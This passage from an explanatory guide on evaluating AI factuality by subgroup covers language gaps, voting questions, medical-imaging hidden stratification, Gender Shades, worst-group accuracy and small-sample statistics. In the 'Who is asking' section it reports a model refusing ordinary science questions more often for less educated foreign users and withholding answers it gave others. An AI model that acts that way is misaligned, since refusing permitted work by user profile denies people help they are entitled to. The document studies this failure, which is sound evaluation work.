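Language had a larger effect in a test of voting questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on 15 questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish. Across all models, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Outdated or inaccurate answers rose only from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, so most of the gap came from accurate answers that left out something a voter needed.

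The decline varied by model. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, a difference that could be chance with 150 answers per language, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. On a separate set of leading questions with false or misleading claims, the models refuted the claims about as often in Spanish as in English. Averaging the two sets would have understated the problem with practical questions in Spanish.

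### Who is asking

A model can also answer the same question differently depending on what it has been told about the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed a short biography of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, which date from early 2024, so the results are evidence that such failures can happen, but they may not hold for current models.

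Their accuracy on SciQ, with matched biographies that differed in education and country, was:

| User described in the biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

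Claude 3 Opus did far worse for the less educated Iranian than either trait alone would suggest. A test that varied only education or only nationality would have missed most of the problem. With other biographies of less educated Iranians, the same model scored about 80%, so the size of the drop depends on the details of the biography. Llama 3-8B became much less accurate even for the more educated American, which suggests that the biographies themselves interfered with its answers. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with these biographies, but with the others it fell by two or three points for less educated users.

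Refusals account for some of Claude's errors. It refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography. In some cases it told a less educated user that it could not give a confident answer but answered the same question correctly for someone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that it refused less educated users from Iran and Russia on certain topics, including anatomy and nuclear power.

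Grouping questions by language or user traits has a practical advantage over grouping them by rarity. An evaluator can keep the question the same and change only the language or the user's biography, so a difference in scores can't come from one set of questions being harder. To vary rarity, the evaluator has to change the subject of the question, and can at best compare questions of the same kind, such as the birth dates of obscure and famous people.

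### Questions where a mistake is costly

Some questions should have their own group even if models answer them as well as other questions, because a wrong answer does more damage. Questions about how, when and where to vote are a good example, and two organisations tested models on them in 2026, before the US midterm elections.

Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on a test of seven chatbots and AI search services. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, which used questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave outdated or wrong answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one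 in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

Across all the test's questions, which also covered candidates and their policies, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. That figure is based on a different definition of error, so it isn't proof that the chatbots were worse on voting logistics. But a voter could learn very little from it about the risk of asking Claude for a registration deadline.

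Results on high-stakes questions can also depend on whether the evaluator uses a company's app or its developer interface, because the app may have extra protections for these topics. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes one such addition to ChatGPT, voting information from the organisation Democracy Works, which a test through the developer interface may miss. De la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for five of their six models and list this as a limitation. Their test, like Gardner's, found OpenAI's model well ahead of Anthropic's. In English, 89% of GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete, compared with 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

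Grading needs more care in these groups too. De la Fuente and colleagues marked an answer incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. Counting only outdated or inaccurate answers as failures would have raised the models' English score from 71% to about 88%. Refusals can also do harm. Gardner reports that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

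High-stakes questions may be common for only a few days. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were specifically about elections or voting. If groups were weighted by their share of a whole year's use, election questions would probably count for much less. People were also much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote on judicial races and ballot measures than in better-known contests. A model is likely to have seen little text about local subjects like these.

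### Choosing a short list in advance

The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing any results. If a model performs equally well on 20 independent groups, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will look significantly different. A developer who sees the results first can also leave out the groups that make its model look bad.

A workable procedure is:

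1. Write down who will rely on the score and which wrong answers would hurt them most. Put those questions on the list even if nobody has shown that models get them wrong.
2. Add properties that made a large difference in tests of recent models. Rarity, reversed questions and language qualify, while plain rephrasing does not.
3. Give each group a rule that two people would apply in the same way. "Obscure" is too vague, but "in the lowest fifth of Wikipedia page views over the past year, across all languages" is not.
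4. Decide what to compare each group with. Use the same question in two versions if possible, and otherwise match the topic and the type of answer.
5. Cut the list to what the budget allows. Five yes-or-no properties already produce 32 combinations, so pick the one or two combinations that matter most, such as obscure people in Spanish.
6. Save the list with a date, along with the settings for thinking and search and whether the test uses the app or the developer interface. If another group looks bad later, test it on new questions before drawing conclusions.

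For a genealogy service with English- and Spanish-speaking customers, the list might be:

| Group | Rule for membership | Comparison | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure people | Lowest fifth of page views, or no Wikipedia page | Famous people, same types of answer | Large recall gap |
| Obscure places | Same rule, for villages and parishes | Obscure people | Separates rarity from reticence about people |
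| Reversed questions | The person is the answer | The same fact with the person in the question | Weaker recall in most models |
| Invented people | Names absent from the service's records | Obscure people who existed | Models make up facts |
| Spanish questions | Translations of English questions | The English originals | More incomplete answers and refusals |
| Living people | No recorded death and born within the past 110 years | People who have died | An error could defame someone |

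A program can apply most of these rules, but the rule for living people will misclassify anyone whose death is missing from the records. Reference answers about obscure people without a Wikipedia page have to come from archives, which makes this group the most expensive on the list.

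## Labelling the groups: methods from medical imaging and fairness research

A list of groups written in advance cannot reveal a failure that nobody thought of. Medical imaging researchers face the same problem, because a single diagnosis such as lung cancer covers tumours that look different on a scan. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding the groups on which a model fails. All three require extra labels only for the test set, which is much smaller than the training set.

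### Listing the groups in advance

In schema completion, an expert writes down the subclasses of a diagnosis before seeing any results, then labels each test image with them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model had an AUROC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 0.981, meaning that it detected 98.1% of the actual fractures. A radiologist labelled the fractures by location and appearance:

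| Type of fracture | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All fractures | 643 | 0.981 |
| Pertrochanteric (below the neck of the thighbone) | 319 | 0.997 |
| Subcapital (just under the head of the thighbone) | 169 | 0.987 |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thighbone) | 81 | 0.911 |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 0.996 |
| Subtle | 38 | 0.900 |

The sensitivities for subtle and cervical fractures are significantly below the overall figure. These figures imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, although only 13% of all the fractures were cervical.

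A model can also do poorly on a large group. In MURA, a set of limb X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal, 43% of the abnormal cases showed degenerative joint disease. A model's AUROC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for this group. It was 0.98 for images with metal hardware, which made up only 11% of the abnormal cases.

Schema completion takes a lot of expert time, and it misses any group the expert leaves out. New treatments and diseases can also make the expert's list obsolete.

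### Reviewing the errors

In error auditing, an expert looks through a model's mistakes for patterns. This takes less work than labelling every possible subclass, and the expert can notice groups that nobody predicted.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a model trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air escape. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

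A drain treats a collapsed lung, so patients without a drain have not been treated yet, and the condition can kill them. The model did worst on these patients, who most needed a diagnosis. This did not show in the overall score because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test already had a drain.

An audit depends on what the reviewer notices, so it can easily miss a group that appears only a few times in the test, even if the model fails on nearly every example in that group.

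### Clustering

A computer can also search for groups by clustering similar images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the activations from near the end of each model and applied k-means, a standard method that divides items into k clusters around average points. They tried two to five clusters, compared the clusters' error rates, and picked a pair in which one rate was high and the other low.

On CXR14, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A reviewer who looked at both would probably have spotted the difference. The method failed on MURA because degenerative disease, the group with the worst AUROC, made up a similar share of both clusters (12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one).

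Clustering takes few resources, but a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. It also misses any group whose members' activations are not close together.

### Why a group fails

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name four causes of poor performance in a group: low prevalence, poor labels, subtle features and misleading cues. Cervical fractures are an example of low prevalence. The original labels for degenerative joint disease were poor, marking only 60% of cases as abnormal. Subtle fractures are hard to see, and the chest drain is a misleading cue. The experiments don't fully separate these causes, since subtle fractures were also rare, at 6% of the total.

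All four can affect factual claims, and they call for different remedies:

| Cause | Example among factual claims | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low prevalence | Claims about people who rarely appear in training text | Web search or more training data |
| Poor labels | Claims whose reference answers are often wrong | Correct the reference answers |
| Subtle features | False claims that differ from the truth by one digit | Train or test on close pairs |
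| Misleading cue | A probe that treats "not" as a sign of falsehood | Train on true and false negated claims |

Faulty reference answers can lower a score, as they did on SimpleQA, so an evaluator should check a sample of the reference answers in a failing group before blaming the model.

### Disaggregated evaluation and Gender Shades

Fairness researchers arrived at a similar practice out of concern that AI systems often work worst for people who are already disadvantaged. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a disaggregated evaluation as one that assesses and reports performance separately for different groups of people.

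The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Women with darker skin made up less than 8% of each of two existing face datasets, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Three people labelled gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin type on a six-point scale. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker", so that a label one point off would rarely put someone in the wrong group.

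The error rates in 2017 were:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Everyone with darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

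Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the dataset but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Separate results for women and for darker-skinned people would have revealed a problem but understated it. For Microsoft's program, both error rates are a little over half the rate for darker-skinned women.

The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African photographs alone, which were of consistent quality and included many people of both skin types. On these photographs, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

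### Design choices

Barocas and colleagues discuss the decisions behind a disaggregated evaluation, several of which apply directly to factual claims. One is whether the evaluation is exploratory or confirmatory. An exploratory evaluation looks for differences worth investigating, while a confirmatory one tests a hypothesis stated beforehand and must account for everything else that could affect the result. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations, including *Gender Shades*, exploratory.

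An evaluator can account for other factors in three ways. For claims about obscure and famous people, these would be:

- Keep the mix of claims that users produce. The scores then reflect actual use, but the two groups may differ in more than fame.
- Hold the other factors constant, for instance by testing only birth dates. This makes the comparison cleaner but hides failures on every other kind of fact.
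- Include several kinds of fact and report each combination. This gives the most conclusive evidence and needs the most claims.

Reusing an existing dataset is cheap, but the dataset may contain too few members of a rare group, and often nobody has labelled them. Writing new claims solves both problems but costs much more.

Barocas and colleagues also warn about systems with several stages. If an evaluator tests face identification only on photographs in which the software has already detected a face, the results leave out everyone whose face it failed to detect. A factuality test has the same problem if it grades only the questions a model attempts.

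Outside evaluators may be more credible than a developer testing its own system, but they can usually see only the system's outputs. They can't probe or cluster a language model's activations unless the developer gives them access.

### Worst-group accuracy

A disaggregated evaluation produces one score for each group, and worst-group accuracy condenses these into a single number, the accuracy in whichever listed group does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it on three tasks in which a misleading cue usually pointed to the right answer:

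| Task | Misleading cue | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Words such as "never" | 82.5% | 65.7% |

They also trained models to minimise the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss. Combined with stopping training early, this raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour to 88.3%, with an average accuracy of 91.8%.

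Sagawa and colleagues made one group for each combination of correct answer and cue, and this method is also useful for truth probes. Suppose a probe calls every negated claim false, and half of those claims are true. Its accuracy on negated claims is 50%, which looks like guessing. Scoring them separately by correct answer gives 0% on the true claims and 100% on the false ones, which shows that the probe gives every negated claim the same answer.

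One of the main weaknesses of worst-group accuracy is that it covers only the groups on the list. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) includes a proof that training for the worst listed group gives no direct control over an omitted one, which may end up worse off than under ordinary training.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) explains that the measure also tends to fall as the number of groups grows. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of judging any claim correctly and each group contains 50 claims. By chance alone, the worst of five groups will score about 85% on average, and the worst of 50 groups about 80%. Adding groups to be thorough therefore makes the model look worse. *Stylized Meta-Album* suggests using the average of the few worst groups, such as the bottom three, as a more stable measure.

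### Clinical studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent medical studies have developed the clustering approach furthest. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) clustered images using both the predictions of the model under test and features from a separate, general-purpose image model. They set the number of groups at 15, identified the groups on one set of images and measured performance on another.

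To check the method, the researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, so that a model would learn to rely on them. The clustering recovered the resulting differences in accuracy without any labels for the marks. On real X-rays, it found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups had about 90%. In a test on skin lesions, one group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions had an accuracy of only 5%, so the model must have classified nearly all the benign ones as malignant.

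Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) later reported a larger analysis in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*. They used a model to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient records. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on those records, such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across groups found by clustering.

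One of the clustered groups consisted disproportionately of men with a high body mass index. The model's accuracy there was 0.89, slightly above its overall accuracy of 0.87, but its sensitivity was 0.10 ± 0.10, meaning it missed about nine out of ten enlarged hearts. Fewer than a tenth of the patients in the group had an enlarged heart, so a program that always answered "no enlarged heart" would have been more than 90% accurate. An evaluator who split the test into groups but looked only at accuracy would have missed this failure.

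The same can happen in groups defined by ordinary patient records. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, a 2026 study, tested a model that detects obstructive lung disease on X-rays. Its sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower for Asian patients than for White patients, and 46 points lower for people aged 18 to 44 than for those aged 65 to 74. In the groups with low sensitivity, the disease was less common and the model was better at recognising patients who did not have it.

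Groups found by clustering are harder to interpret than groups defined by patient records. In their 2026 study, Bissoto and colleagues could not explain some of the groups with any of the recorded information. When they replaced the general-purpose image model with a biomedical one, the range of performance was similar but the groups were different. The link with body mass index disappeared, and there was a new group of older patients with a sensitivity of 0.17.

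Some of the wide range in performance also comes from the method, because it clusters partly on the model's predictions. The group with the lowest accuracy consisted almost entirely of X-rays that the model had classified as showing an enlarged heart. Grouping such X-rays together guarantees a high sensitivity and a low specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly clears), whether or not the patients have anything else in common.

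### Labelling 1,000 factual claims

The opening example of a model with 94.3% accuracy shows how the three methods could work on claims. On a test of 1,000 claims, the model judges about 57 wrongly. Thirty of the claims concern obscure people, and it gets 18 of those wrong, but nobody has labelled them yet. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write rules for about six yes-or-no properties, such as whether the claim is negated, contains a number or is true.
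2. Have two people label the same 100 claims independently, and rewrite any rule on which they often disagree.
3. Label the remaining 900 claims. At 10 seconds per property, this takes one person 15 hours.
4. Calculate the accuracy for claims with and without each property.
5. Mix the 57 misjudged claims with 57 correctly judged ones chosen at random, and look for patterns. About 18 of the misjudged claims will concern obscure people, compared with about one of the others.
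6. Turn the suspected pattern into a rule and apply it to all 1,000 claims. This finds the 30 claims about obscure people and an accuracy of 40%.
7. Cluster the claims by their content or by the model's activations, then read the claims in the clusters with the most errors.
8. Write new claims for every group found in steps 5 to 7, and test the model on them.

Steps 1 to 4 are schema completion, steps 5 and 6 are an error audit, and step 7 is clustering. Step 8 turns an exploratory finding into a confirmatory one. Without step 8, the evaluator would test a pattern on the same errors that suggested it.

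A language model could do most of the labelling in step 3, with the 100 claims labelled by hand as a check. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in *Beyond Metadata* for medical images that lack patient records. They train models to guess details such as age bracket or image quality from the image, then use a small set of images with known details to correct the models' confidence in their guesses.

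The comparison with correct answers in step 5 is easy to skip but important. If half of all the claims contain a number, finding one in 30 of the 57 misjudged claims does not indicate a pattern.

The audit would probably miss a group of five claims about medieval treaties, even if the model got three of them wrong, because three errors out of 57 do not stand out. Clustering could find that group if its claims have similar content, but it may miss the 30 claims about obscure people, because a claim about an obscure chemist is likely to end up with other claims about chemistry. If those 30 claims are spread evenly over 15 clusters, each cluster will have about 67 claims, two of them about obscure people, and an accuracy of about 94%, the same as the whole test. Automated searches designed for language models look for such groups in other ways.

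### Where claims differ from patients

Medicine has a natural starting list of groups. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of ways tissue images vary, including the patient's ethnicity, the stage of disease, uneven staining and the type of scanner. It advises developers to identify the relevant groups before collecting images, and to collect enough images of each for meaningful statistics. Hospitals already record some of this information, and regulators expect results for some groups.

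Nobody has such a list for claims. "Ada Lovelace did not die in 1851" is a true claim that could be grouped by its negation or by its subject, which is a date, a death, a woman, a mathematician and nineteenth-century Britain, among other things. Some properties that matter, such as how obscure the subject is, don't appear in the text, so the evaluator has to look them up. The evaluator can also move a fact into another group by rewording it, so the number of negated claims in a test may reflect only its writers' style.

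Like claims, patients belong to several groups at once, but the problem is worse for claims because there are many more properties to group them by. With ten yes-or-no properties, the combinations would outnumber the claims in the test. For medical images, Li, Li and colleagues consider one property at a time and ignore groups with too few cases. The groups then overlap, so their shares add up to more than 1 and the weighted-average formula for the headline score no longer works. A single mistake can also lower the scores of several groups.

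When groups overlap, it is hard to tell which property is responsible for a low score. A 2025 study of breast X-rays, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, analysed related factors together to address this. Distorted breast tissue raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Density and race were not significantly associated with missed abnormalities, although density did affect false alarms.

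Suppose a model correctly judges 50% of claims about dates and 90% of claims about other facts, no matter how famous the person is. If dates make up 60% of the claims about obscure people and 20% of the claims about famous people, its accuracy is 66% for obscure people and 82% for famous people. The 16-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of date claims, and it disappears when the evaluator compares dates with dates and other facts with other facts.

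Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will generally score differently on groups whose data differ. They recommend supplementing the plain scores with comparisons that control for such differences. They also warn that both kinds of comparison may be invalid if the cases were selected in a biased way, unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about that bias. For example, a test about obscure people has this selection bias if it includes only those whose lives are well documented.

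The evaluator in the example needs both comparisons. Matching the types of fact shows that the developer should work on dates, while the plain score shows that someone who checks this mix of claims about obscure people will get a wrong verdict on 34% of them.

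## Collecting enough questions in each group and stating the uncertainty

In the running example, the model correctly judged 12 of 30 claims about obscure people, or 40%, but it could easily have scored 30% or 50% on another 30 claims of the same kind. Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. The most common method of calculating the interval works well for a headline score based on thousands of questions but badly for a small group.

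### Intervals for small groups

The common method relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages over large samples approximately follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. If a model answers a share p̂ of n questions correctly, the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 18 correct answers out of 20, this gives 77% to 103%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, it gives 100% to 100%, which would mean that 20 questions are enough to be certain the model is perfect.

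The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true accuracy for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the true accuracy instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, the formula is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20, the numerator is 0.996 ± 0.163 and the denominator is 1.192, so the interval runs from 70% to 97%.

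A Bayesian alternative starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. After c correct and i incorrect answers, the updated beliefs follow a Beta(1 + c, 1 + i) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval. Standard statistical software calculates both kinds in one line, and they usually agree closely:

| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
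|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 12 of 30 | 22% to 58% | 25% to 58% | 25% to 58% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, using simulated benchmarks where they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, also contained it less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, even in the smallest tests. When most of the true accuracies lay in a narrow range, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small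 tests, a cautious error that overstates the uncertainty.

The intervals in the table assume that the questions are independent. If an evaluator asks five questions about each of 20 obscure people, and the model tends to know either a lot about a person or nothing, the 100 answers contain little more information than 20 would. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such clustered questions and found that only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

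Clustering can change a conclusion as well as an interval. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, analysed 4,282 speech recordings from only 105 speakers. They found strong evidence that the effects of race and gender on transcription errors were more than additive when they treated the recordings as independent, but that evidence disappeared when they first averaged each speaker's recordings. The simplest precaution for a factual test is to ask one question per subject.

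### How many questions a group needs

To estimate an accuracy p to within d either way, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

questions. For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246. If the questions come from random draws and the group makes up 1% of them, the evaluator needs about 24,600 draws:

| Margin at 80% accuracy | Questions from the group | Random draws if the group's share is 5% | Random draws if it is 1% |
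|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 1,240 | 6,200 |
| 5 points | 246 | 4,920 | 24,600 |
| 3 points | 683 | 13,660 | 68,300 |

About half the time, a random sample will contain fewer questions from the group than planned. An evaluator who has no idea how accurate the model is should assume 50% accuracy, the worst case for sample size, which raises the number of questions needed from 246 to 385.

Detecting a collapse takes far fewer questions than measuring it. If a model gets four out of ten questions right, the Wilson interval is 17% to 69%, which is wide but still clearly below 96%. Reliably telling a true accuracy of 90% from one of 96% takes well over 100 questions.

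Testing a model on two versions of the same questions also reduces the number of questions needed. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in English and 70 in Spanish. If the two sets of questions were unrelated, the 10-point difference would have a margin of error of about 12 points and could be due to chance. But suppose they are translations, and the model gets 66 right in both languages, 14 only in English and 4 only in Spanish. Those 66 questions and the 16 it gets wrong in both languages don't contribute to the difference, so the margin shrinks to about 8 points. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of this paired comparison.

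If a model answers all n questions in a group correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true error rate is r, the chance of getting n questions right in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A model that makes no errors on 30 questions about voter registration deadlines could still have an error rate of about 10%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 questions without a mistake.

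The public sample of AA-Omniscience is much too small to give reliable results by topic. Jackson and colleagues kept all but 600 questions private so that developers could not train on them. They chose the sample to match the full benchmark's mix of topics and to give each model an overall score similar to its score on the full benchmark. But with 42 topics, the sample has only about 14 questions per topic. If a model gets 7 of 14 right, the 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy is 27% to 73%. Jackson and colleagues warn that results from the public set are unreliable even for the six domains, which average about 100 questions each.

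Most of the uncertainty about a topic's score comes from which 14 questions happen to represent it, so running the same questions ten times would not remove it. Repeated runs measure how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Jackson and colleagues ran the full benchmark ten times on several models and found that the overall index barely changed.

### Oversampling a rare group and weighting it back

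An evaluator who can identify a question's group before grading can include more rare questions than random sampling would produce. A test of 1,000 claims could include 300 about obscure people instead of 30, as long as the headline score still gives them a weight of 3%. If the model judges 672 of the 700 familiar claims and 120 of the 300 obscure ones correctly, its raw score is 79.2%. Weighting its accuracy on familiar claims (96%) and obscure ones (40%) by the groups' real shares gives a headline score of 94.3%.

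Oversampling makes the headline slightly less precise and the group's own score much more precise:

| Margin of error | 970 familiar, 30 obscure | 700 familiar, 300 obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Accuracy on obscure people | 17.5 points | 5.5 points |

Weighting back requires a good estimate of the group's real share and a random sample of questions within the group. Random sampling is hard with data from a live service, where people often review a conversation because a user complained. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this problem with chatbot responses that users had rated. They sampled rejected responses about twice as often as the others, then averaged the ratings as if the sample were random. The error persisted as the sample grew, while the intervals narrowed,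 so the 95% intervals missed the true rating far more than 5% of the time.

If the evaluator knows each question's chance of selection, dividing each question's score by that chance removes the bias. Those chances are unknown for a collection of complaints, so it is useful for finding types of failure but can't show how common they are.

### Dividing a fixed budget between groups

Checking answers costs money, so evaluators often have to divide a fixed number of questions among groups. The classic method is Neyman allocation, which dates from 1934. It makes the number of questions from each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). For right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation is √(a(1 − a)), where a is the group's accuracy. This is largest when accuracy is 50%, so if two groups are the same size, the one with accuracy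 closer to 50% gets more questions.

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall average but may not give precise results for each group. Keto and Pahkinen, in *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, contrast it with a method by Bankier that aims for precise group estimates on average. Molefe (2022) describes a common form of that method, power allocation, in which each group's sample size is proportional to the group's size raised to a power, such as ½ (the square root).

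Model X from the earlier example is 95% accurate on familiar facts, 80% on specialist facts and 40% on obscure people. These groups' shares are again 80%, 15% and 5%. We could split 600 questions among them as follows.

| Method | Familiar | Specialist | Obscure | Margin for the headline | Margin for obscure people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to share | 480 | 90 | 30 | 2.2 points | 17.5 points |
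| Neyman | 404 | 139 | 57 | 2.1 points | 12.7 points |
| Square root of share | 357 | 154 | 89 | 2.1 points | 10.2 points |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | 2.6 points | 6.8 points |

The square-root split estimates the headline score almost as precisely as Neyman's split does, and it is clearly more precise for questions about obscure people. If the group results matter most, equal samples are the best choice here, since they widen the headline score's margin of error by only half a point.

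Keto and Pahkinen note that a proportional sample may give a very small group fewer than two units, too few to calculate a standard error. According to the studies that Molefe reviews, even theoretically optimal designs can give the smallest groups nothing, and simpler designs that give every group some of the sample are nearly as precise. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum number of questions for each listed group before dividing the rest of the sample.

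Neyman allocation also requires the accuracies that the test is supposed to measure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) solves this with a pilot of 10 answers per group. It estimates each group's accuracy as (correct answers + ½) / 11 and uses the estimates to allocate the remaining budget. Without this adjustment, a group with ten correct pilot answers would have an estimated standard deviation of zero and receive no further questions, even though its error rate could still be above 25%.

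Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, replace the pilot with a smaller model. The model answers each question ten times, and they group the questions by how much its answers differ in meaning. On average, this matched the precision of random sampling with 22.9% fewer expert labels. But the method estimates a single overall score, and its groups reflect the smaller model's uncertainty, so the savings don't carry over to measuring accuracy on questions about obscure people or questions in Spanish.

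### Borrowing strength from other groups

Some groups remain small whatever the budget, especially combinations such as obscure people in Spanish. Herlihy and colleagues estimate the accuracy of such groups with structured regression, which uses results from related groups. They predict a group's accuracy as a baseline plus an effect for each of its properties, an effect for the exact combination, and effects for other measured factors. For obscure people in Spanish, those would be an obscurity effect, a Spanish effect, a combination effect, and perhaps an effect of question length. The method chooses the effects that minimise

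Σ (predicted accuracy − observed accuracy)² / σ² + λ × (sum of the absolute effects)

where the first sum runs over all groups and σ² is the sampling variance of the group's observed accuracy. Dividing by σ² gives small, noisy groups less influence. If λ is 0, every group keeps its observed accuracy. If λ is very large, every group gets the same average. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by cross-validation, fitting the model on nine tenths of the data and checking it on the remaining tenth, ten times over.

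One test of structured regression used hospital records of patients with diabetes, with samples of 5,000 admissions and 32 groups based on race, age and sex. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and one had six. Structured regression was substantially more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older methods that pull the group estimates towards their average had errors similar to those of structured regression.

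For one measure, the share of high-risk patients the system missed, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups even with this method. They concluded that the samples were too small to settle the question and that the result was not evidence of equal performance. Similarly, a wide interval that includes the headline score is not evidence that the system performs as well on that group as the headline score suggests.

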